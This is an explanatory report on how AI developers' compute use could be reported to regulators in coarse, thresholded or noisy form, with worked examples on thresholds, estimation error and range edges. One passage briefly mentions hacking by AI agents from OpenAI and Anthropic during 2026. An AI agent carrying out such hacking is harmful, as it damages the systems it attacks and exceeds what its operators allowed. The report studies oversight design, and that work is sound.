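# Coarse and Differentially Private Reporting of AI Compute Use

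## Who reports AI compute use, to whom, and what customers want hidden

A usage report is a statement to a regulator, another body or the public of how much computing power ("compute") an AI developer used in some period. Governments are interested in these reports because building the most capable AI models takes very large amounts of compute. Developers tend to treat the same figures as trade secrets. Coarse and differentially private reporting are meant to satisfy both sides by putting less information in the report. A company might report only that its use passed a threshold, or give a range instead of the figure. It might add random noise calibrated to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a released result may depend on any one protected piece of data. Or an authority might publish only totals over many customers. None of these methods needs special hardware.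 Very little research deals with them for AI compute, and most of what anyone knows about them comes from statistical theory and older reporting regimes in other fields.

### Compute, training runs and thresholds

Compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the number of FLOP a task uses to the distance a car has travelled. The car's speed then corresponds to FLOP per second, which engineers use to rate chips. Some rules are based on speed. According to *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a US export rule of November 2026 applies to overseas data centers that give certain Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a rating of chip capacity.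 Such a rule concerns how much a customer could compute, while a usage report covers how much it actually computed.

A training run is the process in which a model learns from data. Most of the compute goes into pre-training on a very large dataset, after which developers refine the model with steps that use less compute, such as fine-tuning. Developers have no agreed standard for which compute to count, so two people could honestly report different totals for the same model. Pistillo and colleagues note that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU's AI Act counts all compute used to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

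Many developers do not own the chips they train on. They are customers of a compute provider, a company such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud that operates chips and rents or supplies them. A developer that runs its own data centers is both provider and customer. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose applying the same duties to these firms as to other providers, because a developer could otherwise avoid those duties by labelling its use as internal.

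Laws usually set a reporting threshold, an amount of training compute above which a report or some other duty is required. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, starts at 10^26 FLOP, but none of the six main duties listed in the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) is to report compute use. In the US, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a federal threshold of 10^26 FLOP for providers to report large training runs by foreign customers, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. A new federal threshold is still disputed. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the former White House adviser's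 objection that a proposed cutoff is about a hundred times below the leading models, which he puts at roughly 10^27 FLOP.

### Why regulators would want the figures

A government can find out where large data centers are and who owns them, but this reveals little about who is training what, because developers rent computing power and paying customers use most of the capacity remotely. Usage reports could help fill this gap. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) discusses requiring providers to verify the identity of large customers and report large use. With trustworthy reports, backed by outside audits, a regulator could gain some assurance that nobody is training an especially risky model unannounced, and could trace the responsible firm faster after an incident. The reports would also help estimate the environmental impact of training.

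Heim and colleagues give another reason to ask providers as well as developers: rules that rely on developers' own reports are weak when developers benefit from misreporting, and a provider can check those reports against its own records. The provider does not need to know what a customer was running, because no single run can use more compute than the customer's total. If that total is below the threshold, the customer cannot have crossed it with that provider. The customer may also have used another provider, so Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a common format that lets someone add up a customer's use across them.

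All this assumes that compute is a fair proxy for risk. Sastry and colleagues accept that it is a poor proxy for specialized systems such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures and took fewer than 10^23 FLOP. The proxy also becomes less reliable over time. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months, so a fixed amount of compute yields more capability each year. They conclude that a threshold should work as a filter that triggers a closer look. A filter can use a less precise number than a final judgement needs, except near the threshold, where a small error changes the result and where most of the difficulty with less revealing reports arises.

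### What an exact figure gives away

Leading developers increasingly withhold how much compute a model took. According to Sastry and colleagues, a regulator may ask for details so confidential that only a few of the developer's employees have access to them.

An exact compute figure shows the scale of a developer's effort and lets others estimate its spending. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, if the chips work at 34% of their peak rate. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, those 130 million or so chip-hours would cost about $260 million. A rival could then tell roughly what it would take to match the model. Sastry and colleagues put this harm first when they discuss leaks.

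Once a model is on the market, a competitor can compare its test results with the reported FLOP to see whether the developer used compute more efficiently than the competitor does. If so, the competitor knows there is a better method to look for. Sastry and colleagues worry about this for states as well as firms, since a hint may let others rediscover a technique sooner than they would have unaided.

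A series of reports can also reveal a developer's training schedule. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January. Anthropic disclosed this voluntarily, but if it hadn't, a rival with access to exact quarterly figures might have inferred the delay from a missing peak at the end of the year. The inference would be shaky, because a developer can give the free chips other work, and total use then barely changes.

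The harm from disclosing a compute figure depends on who receives it. The regulator has the best claim to the figure and can be put under a duty of confidentiality. But Sastry and colleagues judge that a regulator collecting such figures from every large developer becomes a uniquely attractive target for commercial and state espionage. Staff who move between the regulator and the firms also carry knowledge with them. Blurring a figure before it reaches the regulator is therefore useful even when everyone trusts the regulator, because nobody can steal the exact figure from a regulator that never received it.

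Customers most fear competitors seeing their compute use. Competitors know the business and can combine a reported number with their own costs and what they hear about hiring and chip orders, so they can learn more from it than an outsider could. Some competitors, such as Google and Microsoft, also supply compute to other AI model developers. No method of reporting hides a customer's use from the company that supplies the chips, so a customer whose provider is also a rival has to rely on contracts and internal barriers.

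Competitors can read published reports too, but publication is still useful, and some of it is voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included a measure of how the company allocates its compute, intended to give outsiders a view of the pace of progress. New rules can also add unexpected recipients. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the US export rule of November 2026 requires chip suppliers to ask whether the customers of certain foreign data centers have ties to China or other listed countries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects suppliers and operators to need more information on how customers use capacity. Usage data may therefore reach a business partner before it reaches any authority.

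A method can protect information from one recipient but not from another. If a regulator collects exact figures and publishes only their total, competitors learn less, but the regulator still has the exact figures. If the provider adds noise before sending its report, even the regulator receives only an approximate figure.

### What providers already record, and what the law lets a government ask for

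Usage reports would require little new measurement. Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and held six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. Providers already keep customers' names, payment details and access data. They log which hardware each customer rents and for how many hours, and they monitor the power draw and network traffic of their clusters. Some also record how busy each chip is. They have typically designed their services so that they cannot inspect the customer's code, training data or model settings. The billing record matters most for a usage report because customers can hardly falsify it.

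From that record a provider can estimate compute by multiplication:

compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × seconds × utilization

Utilization is the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve on average. The provider often has to assume it, which makes the result rough, as with the estimate of 60,000 chips for 10^26 operations. An H100's peak rate for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic is about 10^15 FLOP per second, and 60,000 of them running for 90 days at 34% utilization would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. At that peak rate, about 38,000 chips would be enough for 10^26, and the cost calculated above would fall from $260 million to about $160 million. Heim and colleagues do not state the peak rate they used. Counters on the chips allow a much more precise count, but they register every operation, including those unrelated to the run in question.

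In the United States, whether the government may demand such records depends partly on the Constitution. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, distinguishes objective measurements of compute from intrusive disclosures. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but it generally does not protect routine business records that a third party keeps of its dealings with a customer. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied this rule to the telephone numbers a person dials, which the telephone company records for its own purposes. Lu expects courts to treat purchased compute and usage logs the same way. Training data that a customer has encrypted would probably stay protected.

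The First Amendment applies because a reporting duty compels a company to make a statement. Courts allow this for purely factual and uncontroversial commercial information, provided the duty is justified and not too burdensome. Lu thinks a record of when a training run took place and how much compute it used should meet that test. A provider's opinion on whether a customer's model could be used maliciously may well fail it, and an order to write software that breaks the customer's encryption would likely count as compelled speech.

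Lu is predicting how courts would rule, by analogy with cases about telephones, e-mail and product warnings. If the prediction is right, customers cannot expect these two amendments to keep an exact usage figure from a regulator, and any protection has to come from how lawmakers design the report. Lu also notes that the scheme becomes less useful to a regulator that receives less information.

### Six customers and two yardsticks

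This report compares the methods using an invented example. One provider serves six customers over a 90-day quarter. Each customer does only one training run, so its total use equals the compute of that run. Compute is measured in units of 10^25 FLOP, and the threshold is 10 units, or 10^26 FLOP, as in California.

| Customer | Use in the quarter (units of 10^25 FLOP) | Distance from the threshold |
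|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 above |
| B | 9.5 | 0.5 below |
| C | 6 | 4 below |
| D | 1.5 | 8.5 below |
| E | 0.6 | 9.4 below |
| F | 0.4 | 9.6 below |
| Total | 30 | |

Only A has crossed the threshold. B's is a near-threshold run, meaning that its compute is just under the threshold, whatever the reason. B may have run out of budget at 9.5 units or may have wanted to avoid a report, and the number is the same either way. None of the six is at the frontier, which would be 100 units if the frontier is taken as 10^27 FLOP.

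The example treats the six figures as exact, but real accounting is less precise. If the provider calculated B's 9.5 units by assuming 34% utilization, and the true utilization was 36%, then B used slightly more than 10 units and owed a report.

The first yardstick is disclosure, or how much a report narrows its recipient's prior beliefs. One measure is the width of the range that remains. Suppose a rival knows only that B used between 0 and 20 units. A report that B did not cross the 10-unit threshold narrows the range to between 0 and 10, half its original width. A report of B's use to the nearest 0.1 unit narrows it to a width of 0.1.

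Width is easy to picture, but it cannot compare reports of different kinds very well, and for that purpose information theory offers the bit. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. If a report can take k different values, and the recipient expected them with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the information it conveys on average is at most

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ) ≤ log₂ k

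A report with k possible values conveys at most log₂ k bits, and it reaches that limit when all k values are equally likely. A yes-or-no report therefore conveys at most one bit. A figure to the nearest 0.1 unit on a scale up to 20 has about 200 possible values, so it conveys at most about 7.6 bits. Because the limit applies to each report, four quarterly yes-or-no reports can convey up to four bits.

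This limit is an average, and a single surprising report can exceed it. If a rival is 99% sure that F stayed under the threshold, a yes-or-no report on whether F reached it conveys only about 0.08 bits on average, because the rival nearly always gets the answer it expected. In the one case in a hundred where the answer is yes, the rival learns 6.6 bits. The low average is therefore less reassuring to a customer whose use has suddenly grown than to one whose use is steady.

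The other measure is the detection rate, the share of real threshold crossings that a test flags. It is only meaningful alongside the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that the same test flags, because a regulator that investigates everybody detects every crossing but has a false-alarm rate of 100%. In the example, a rule that flags all use above 9 units catches A but also B. If B counts as harmless because it stayed under the threshold, the rule flags one of the five harmless customers, a false-alarm rate of 20%.

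Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high for software that guesses what kind of work a customer is running, when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. With five harmless customers a quarter, a 5% false-alarm rate produces one wrongful suspicion a year on average.

Exact reporting is at one end of both scales. A regulator with the six true figures flags A and nobody else, which is a 100% detection rate with no false alarms. It can also see that B stopped half a unit short, and anyone else who obtains the list can see all of this too.

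## Reporting only that a threshold was crossed

A regulator that wants to know only whether a duty applies can ask for a yes-or-no answer. If x is a customer's compute in the quarter and T is the reporting threshold, the provider reports 1 when x is greater than T and 0 otherwise. This is called a threshold-crossing report, or one-bit report.

In the example, the threshold T is 10 units, so the provider reports 1 for A and 0 for the other five customers. If its accounts are exact, the detection rate is 100% with no false alarms, and the regulator can identify who crossed the threshold as well as it could with the full list. If the regulator already expected about one customer in six to cross, each report conveys 0.65 bits on average, compared with up to 7.6 bits for a figure to the nearest 0.1 unit.

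The regulator loses everything else on the list. It can't distinguish B at 9.5 units from F at 0.4, or A at 12 units from a frontier run at 100. If it suspects a miscount among the five customers below the threshold, it has no reason to audit B first, and if it audits one of them at random, it picks B one time in five.

The provider could file a 0 or a 1 for every customer each quarter, or file only when a customer crosses the threshold. Filing only on a crossing hides more, because the regulator never learns that B to F are customers. But a missing report is weaker evidence than a signed "no", because the provider may be late or unaware of the rule, and nobody has made a statement that a court could later find false.

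### What goes into the total

Two rules can share a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and still produce opposite answers about the same company, depending on what they add together.

California's SB 53 counts compute separately for each model. According to the National Law Review, it covers anyone who "has trained or initiated the training" of a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The Argentine newspaper La Nación, in *Artificial Intelligence Act*, reports that the total includes compute for fine-tuning and later modifications. A model that was below the threshold at release can therefore cross it months later. Compute providers usually cannot tell which of a customer's chip-hours went into which model, so a count for each model has to come from the developer.

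A count by customer is much easier for the provider. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that US providers verify the identity of large customers, as banks do, and report high-risk ones to the government. Egan and Heim want the threshold in total operations because providers already bill by the chip-hour, which converts into operations. But the bill covers everything the customer did with the chips, including running finished models for users. Egan and Heim leave that use out of their discussion, but a provider cannot tell it from training by chip-hours alone.

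A regulator would learn nothing from a one-bit report on a customer as large as Anthropic. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data note by Josh You from the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Renting chips for one run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $260 million on the assumptions used earlier, so that money would pay for roughly 38 such runs. The report would be a 1 every quarter, whatever the company was training.

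Each provider also sees only the compute it supplies. If a developer uses 6 units at one provider and 6 at another, both report a 0 for it, whether it split the work to evade the threshold or because it couldn't get enough chips from one provider. Egan and Heim say that providers need to collaborate to limit evasion of a threshold, and they ask the US government to publish guidance on what providers may share without breaching antitrust law. Asking for one bit on a provider's total use would not help, because the provider in the example, which supplied 30 units, would have reported the same bit if all six customers had used 5 each.

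A rule can also require developers to report planned compute. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pre-training. Under such a rule, A would report before its run began. But plans can change. If B had planned a run of 11 units and stopped at 9.5, it would have reported a crossing that never happened. Erben and colleagues also want more clarity on how certain a developer must be of exceeding the threshold before it has to notify.

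The result also depends on the period over which compute is counted. If A's 90-day run had begun halfway through a quarter, each calendar quarter would contain 6 units, and A would get a 0 both times. A total over the last 90 days, recalculated daily, would catch the run. A running total that never resets would catch it too, but if the total is kept by customer, every customer who keeps using compute eventually crosses the threshold. F, at 0.4 units a quarter, would cross after a little over six years without ever having trained a large model. A running total for each model avoids this because the developer eventually stops training the model.

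Finally, experiments can take more compute than the run that produces the finished model. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to the parameters (the learned numbers) of a model the developer deploys, with specific exclusions. That wording leaves out an abandoned trial run, which a customer-level count includes. If all development took between two and four times the compute of the final run, B's total would be between 19 and 38 units and C's between 12 and 24, so both would cross the threshold. D would stay below it even at four times.

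| What the rule counts | Who gets a 1 |
|---|---|
| Actual compute of each run, threshold 10 units | A |
| Planned compute, if B had planned 11 units | A, B |
| Use per calendar quarter, if A's run began halfway through one | Nobody |
| Each customer's total over two quarters like this one | A, B, C |
| All development, at two to four times the final run | A, B, C |
| Actual compute of each run, threshold 1 unit (10^25 FLOP) | A, B, C, D |

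A lawmaker can thus change who has to report without touching the threshold.

### The EU's notification duty and errors in the estimate

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission under Article 52 when its general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. Unlike a provider reporting on its customers, the developer reports on itself. With the threshold at 1 unit, A, B, C and D would all have to notify the Commission.

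To know whether it has crossed, the developer has to estimate its compute, and Erben and colleagues present two ways of doing so. One starts from the hardware, multiplying chips, time and utilization as a provider would. The other starts from the model. For a standard language model the usual approximation is

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

where a token is a word or piece of a word. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 32 trillion tokens, comes to 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula leaves out work that the chips repeated after a crash, which the chip-hours include. The same run might come out at 9.6 units by one method and 10.3 by the other, and at a threshold of 10 units the choice of method would then decide the report.

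The Commission's guidelines reportedly accept an error of up to 30% in these estimates, so a run of 9.5 units could honestly be estimated at anything from 6.65 to 12.35. A could estimate its 12 units as 8.4, report no crossing, and still have followed the rules. Any run with a true size between about 7.7 and 14.3 units could be estimated as above or below a 10-unit threshold.

How often this would happen depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15%, so that about 95% of estimates are within 30% of the truth. A run like A's would then show up as a crossing about 87% of the time, down from 100% with exact accounts, and a run like B's about 36% of the time. C is so far below the threshold that it would almost never show up as a crossing.

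A cautious regulator could ask for a report whenever the true figure might plausibly be above the threshold. Since a run of exactly 10 units can appear as 7, it would have to ask for one whenever the estimate exceeds 7 units. Detection of A would rise above 99%, but B would report about 96% of the time and even C about 13% of the time. Customers in B's position would be right to see this as effectively lowering the threshold.

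The margin does little harm when no run is near the threshold. At the EU's own threshold of 1 unit, D's 1.5 units could be estimated at as little as 1.05 and E's 0.6 at as much as 0.78, so all six customers would stay on the correct side. But a one-bit report doesn't show whether customers are spread out like this or crowded around the threshold.

### What the date of a crossing gives away

A single yes-or-no answer at the end of a quarter discloses very little, only one bit. A notice sent as soon as the threshold is crossed discloses more because it also reveals the date of the crossing.

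Suppose a rival knows when A began its run and assumes that A used its chips steadily. A crosses 10^26 FLOP on day 75. Seventy-five days are 6.48 million seconds, so

10^26 FLOP ÷ 6.48 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP per second

If each chip achieves an effective 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's peak rate, A is using roughly 39,000 chips. The rival can also project that, at this rate, A will have used 12 units by day 90. Because the notice dates the crossing to within a day, this projection is accurate to about 0.2 units, nearly as precise as the report to the nearest 0.1 unit that the one-bit report was supposed to replace. The notice could come on any of 90 days or not at all, so it has 91 possible values and can convey up to 6.5 bits.

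The rival also learns from the absence of a notice. If day 60 passes without one, the rival knows that A is averaging less than one unit every six days and will finish the quarter below 15 units.

Uncertain assumptions widen the estimate, but it can still be useful to a rival. If the rival's guess at the start date could be off by ten days in either direction, the range is 34,000 to 45,000 chips, which is still narrow enough to compare with its own cluster. Uncertainty about utilization matters more. If utilization could be anywhere between 30% and 50% of peak, the range is 31,000 to 51,000 chips. A run that pauses or adds chips halfway through would mislead the rival further. Start dates are not always secret. Anthropic, for example, announced that it had moved the pre-training of its next model to January. A planned-compute report can also reveal the start date, so a rule that requires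 one notice at the beginning of a run and another at the crossing supplies both dates the calculation needs.

The provider can make the time of a crossing harder to infer by collecting all crossings in a period and reporting them together at the end, without dates. Delaying each notice by a fixed time doesn't help once people know the length of the delay, because they can subtract it. The next table shows how batching changes what a rival can infer about A, still assuming steady use and a known start.

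| When the provider reports crossings | A's 90-day use, as a rival would infer it (units) | Longest wait for the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| On the day | 12.0 to 12.2 | 1 day |
| At the end of each week | 11.7 to 12.9 | 7 days |
| At the end of each 30-day month | 10 to 15 | 30 days |
| At the end of the quarter | 10 or more | 90 days |

Weekly batches protect A very little. Monthly batches protect A better, leaving a range five units wide, and quarterly batches reduce the report to a single bit again.

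Batching delays the notice to the regulator. A adds about 0.13 units a day, so it can add 4 units without the regulator knowing during a 30-day wait and 12 during a 90-day wait. In the example, a same-day notice would reach the regulator 15 days before A's run ends. The monthly and quarterly batches would both arrive on day 90, when the training is over and the regulator can act only on what A does with the model.

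The provider can notify the regulator on the day a developer crosses the threshold while the public sees only a quarterly list, which keeps the exact date from rivals. But the regulator then holds a file of dated notices that is worth stealing. A developer more worried about theft than delay might prefer to report its plans in advance and never report the crossing date to anyone.

### The 2026 dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

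In December 2026 Anthropic volunteered something very close to a one-bit report on its own models. It said that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability, had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, according to the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 (*Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流*, 5 December 2026).

This disclosure is even coarser than a list of zeros, because "most" doesn't specify which models were under the line or how many. Competitors can still learn something valuable from it. A rival that was 90% sure a leading Claude model had needed more than 10^26 FLOP, and now concludes that it needed less, has learned 3.3 bits from a single "no". It has also learned that methods can be more efficient than it had supposed. Anthropic evidently considered this acceptable, but it withholds other information. Co-founder Sam McCandlish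 defended the company's redactions when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed its internal data. He argued that revealing exactly what is speeding up Anthropic's research would be "commercially sensitive" and could give others a road map, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News.

Going by Anthropic's statement, a threshold-crossing report at 10^26, the line SB 53 uses to define a frontier model, would have been 0 for most of the year's Claude models, including some of those a regulator would most want to hear about. Such a report can detect every crossing and still miss most of the important models. However, the statement, as the agency relayed it, does not specify which stages of training it counts, and SB 53 counts later modifications as well. A single model above the line also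 makes its developer a "frontier developer" under the law, with duties such as reporting critical safety incidents. Even so, the law requires little, because the definition of a reportable incident is narrow, as CalMatters notes in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The article adds that advocates of tighter regulation want the definition to cover more events like that year's hacking by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

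If better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute about every nine months, as the estimates cited earlier suggest, a developer in December 2026 could match a 10^26 FLOP model of October 2023 with roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues add that pre-training compute is now less closely linked to capability, because developers also gain a good deal from synthetic data and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers.

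When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it asked for the law's compute threshold to cover more in future, according to La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic*. In 2026 it gave members of Congress a draft federal bill. 24/7 Wall St., in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), describes the draft as classifying models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. David Sacks, the former White House adviser who had called that threshold a hundred times too low, granted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but argued that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

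He has a point if compute is the only test. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $26 million at the rental price assumed earlier, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price will probably fall. But the framework behind the bill also considers a developer's finances. Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), explains that the framework, published by Anthropic in June, would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. If the bill keeps those tests, it will not cover most start-ups, however much compute they use. The law firm stresses that the draft is early and private, so its final scope is uncertain.

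Sacks and Anthropic also want to use the threshold for different purposes. A threshold meant to catch every model above some level of capability has to fall as algorithms improve, and 10^25 may already be too high for that. If the aim is to identify the leading companies, the threshold has to rise with their spending. Erben and colleagues favour targeting the leaders, using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and adjusting the threshold regularly. But Anthropic's disclosure suggests that this is also difficult, since some leading models may have used less compute than less capable ones.

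California has so far kept its 10^26 threshold. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Legislators replaced this power with a yearly report in which the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature. A broader review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 16 November 2026, but it is not binding, according to UA.News in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The office of the Governor of California, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes one of the proposals as setting baseline standards for all AI companies, while UA.News describes it as setting standards for major developers. If the standards applied to all companies, the 10^26 threshold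 would matter much less.

The review also recommends that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, as CalMatters reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That would add another unit of account, compute by purpose, which a provider cannot determine from its bills.

Some developers are considering a measure other than compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before its later training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and hold back at each one until they can monitor their models well enough. As with compute, a developer could report crossing such a limit in one bit, and a strong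 model would no longer stay below the limit just because its training algorithm was more efficient. But Kaplan notes that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A provider also cannot observe loss, so the regulator would have to rely entirely on the developer's report.

Much of the dispute over the 10^25 FLOP threshold is about the duties that follow a crossing, such as testing and outside review, which are expensive, whereas a one-bit report is cheap. Congress could require only the report at 10^25 FLOP and keep the heavier duties for 10^26, so a start-up that crossed only the lower threshold would just have to report that it had. If customers answered yes or no at each threshold, the regulator could tell B from F, because customers would in effect be reporting in three ranges, below 10^25, between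 the two thresholds, and above 10^26.

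## Reporting use in coarse ranges

A provider that reports in coarse ranges files only the interval in which a customer's use falls, chosen from a short fixed list. The boundaries between the intervals are its edges. With edges e₁ < e₂ < … < eₘ there are m + 1 ranges, and the provider picks the one for which

eₖ < x ≤ eₖ₊₁

where x is the customer's compute in the quarter. The lowest range starts at zero and the highest has no upper limit. A threshold-crossing report is the simplest case, with one edge and two ranges.

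Every legal threshold has to be the edge of a range. If the threshold were 10 units but the edges were 5 and 20, A at 12 units and B at 9.5 would share a range, and the regulator couldn't tell which of them had passed the threshold.

### Why the ranges widen as use grows

The ranges have to cover very different amounts of compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), frontier training compute has doubled about every six months and grown by a factor of 350 million over 13 years.

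Ranges of equal width work poorly across such a scale. If each were 10 units wide, B, C, D, E and F would all fall in the lowest one, while two frontier runs of 99 and 101 units would fall in different ranges. Ranges one unit wide would still put E and F together, and they would reveal the size of a 100-unit run to within about 1%, giving the least protection to the largest customers, who have the most to hide.

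Spacing the edges by ratio avoids this. Each edge is a fixed multiple of the one below it, so the report shows every customer's use only to within the same factor. A multiple of √10, or about 3.16, gives two ranges for every tenfold increase, and about 17 such ranges would span the 350-million-fold growth. A developer that kept pace with the frontier would move up one range roughly every ten months.

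Errors in compute estimates are also proportional to the amount, and a range narrower than the error implies more precision than the accounts have. With the 30% tolerance in the EU guidelines, a customer could be put in the wrong range if its true use was less than 1.43 times or more than 2.43 times the lower edge. On a logarithmic scale, those two parts make up slightly over half of each range. Ranges a full factor of ten wide would cut this to just over a quarter, but the regulator would know less about every customer.

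### The six customers in ranges

Edges at 0.1, 0.316, 1, 3.16, 10 and 31.6 units make seven ranges. The edge at 1 is the EU threshold and the edge at 10 is California's, so one report shows whether use is above each threshold.

| Range (units of 10^25 FLOP) | Customers | Customers after adding an edge at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | None | None |
| 0.1 to 0.316 | None | None |
| 0.316 to 1 | E, F | E, F |
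| 1 to 3.16 | D | D |
| 3.16 to 10 | B, C | C (3.16 to 8), B (8 to 10) |
| 10 to 31.6 | A | A |
| Above 31.6 | None | None |

A report that uses seven ranges conveys at most 2.8 bits, compared with 7.6 bits for a figure rounded to the nearest 0.1 unit. If the regulator wants to audit a customer close to the threshold, it now has two candidates, B and C, and picks B half the time instead of one time in five. It can also see that four customers are above 10^25 FLOP and one is above 10^26, which is useful to a legislature debating where to set the threshold.

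An extra edge at 8 units makes eight ranges and raises the limit to 3 bits. B is now alone between 8 and 10, and anyone who reads the report knows its use to within 25%. At the rental price assumed earlier, a rival could estimate that B's run cost $210 million to $260 million. Without the extra edge, the low end of that estimate would have been about $80 million.

The new edge raises the limit on the whole report by only 0.2 bits, but B loses much more than that. Suppose a rival thought B equally likely to be anywhere between 3.16 and 10 on a logarithmic scale. The rival would have put the chance that B was between 8 and 10 at about 19%, so it learns 2.4 bits about B from the new edge, compared with only 0.3 bits about C.

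In return, the regulator catches more miscounts. If estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15%, as assumed earlier, A's 12 units appear as less than 10 about 13% of the time, and nine out of ten of those estimates lie between 8 and 10. If the regulator checks everyone in that range against better records, it finds A nearly 99% of the time, up from 87%. C is rarely checked, because its estimate exceeds 8 only about 1% of the time. B faces either a crossing report or a check about 85% of the time, although it never crossed the threshold.

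No choice of range edges avoids this. The regulator can separate B from C only if their reports differ, and then every other reader can separate them too. Finer ranges near the threshold help detection by exposing the customers nearest to it, whether they were avoiding a report or just needed 9.5 units. The provider can limit this exposure by sending the finer ranges only to the regulator and the wider range to everyone else.

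### What outside knowledge adds

Rounding a figure into a range hides it from a recipient who has no other information, but guarantees no protection against one who does. Two amounts on either side of a range's edge always produce different reports, however close they are. If a rival has already worked out that B used either 9.9 or 10.1 units, the rival can tell from the report which it was.

Small changes near the edge of a range are revealing for the same reason. Suppose B uses 9.5 units in one quarter and 10.1 in the next, which moves it from the range below 10 to the range above. A rival who knows from the size of B's cluster that its use never changes by more than 10% between quarters can conclude that the earlier figure was above 9.09 and the later one below 11. A change from 5 units to 5.3 would have left B in the same range.

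A series of reports can narrow the figure even for a customer that starts well away from an edge. Say C begins at 6 units and grows by 20% a quarter, and a rival knows the growth rate. C's use goes to 7.2, then 8.64, then 10.37, so its range changes in the fourth quarter. The rival can calculate backwards:

10 ÷ 1.2³ < C's first figure ≤ 10 ÷ 1.2²

which puts the first figure between 5.79 and 6.94 units. If the growth continues, C passes the next edge, at 31.6, seven quarters later. The rival can then narrow the first figure to between 5.79 and 6.13, and so knows C's current use to within about 6%. Each edge works like the threshold in the crossing-date calculation, and a scheme with six edges offers six chances to make it.

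Two authorities that use different ranges create another leak. Suppose a second authority also spaces its edges by a factor of 3.16 but places them at 2, 6.3 and 20 units. B falls between 3.16 and 10 in one report and between 6.3 and 20 in the other. Anyone with both reports knows that B is between 6.3 and 10, a narrower range than either authority chose to collect.

Authorities can prevent this by agreeing on fixed edges. If one of them needs more detail, it can divide the common ranges further without moving those edges, and a reader who combines the two reports then learns no more than the finer one contains. In the United States, for example, EPA's *Toxic Chemical Release Inventory Reporting Forms and Instructions* (2026) places a site storing 60,000 pounds of a chemical in a range of 10,000 to 99,999 pounds. The federal rule for another form, as reproduced by the compliance publisher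 J. J. Keller (2025), places it in a range of 50,000 to 74,999 pounds. The second range lies inside the first, so combining them adds nothing. But under an older copy of the rule, also from J. J. Keller, state and local bodies may demand specific amounts or set their own ranges, provided these are no broader. The edges of those ranges need not line up with the federal ones, so combining the reports could reveal more than either does alone.

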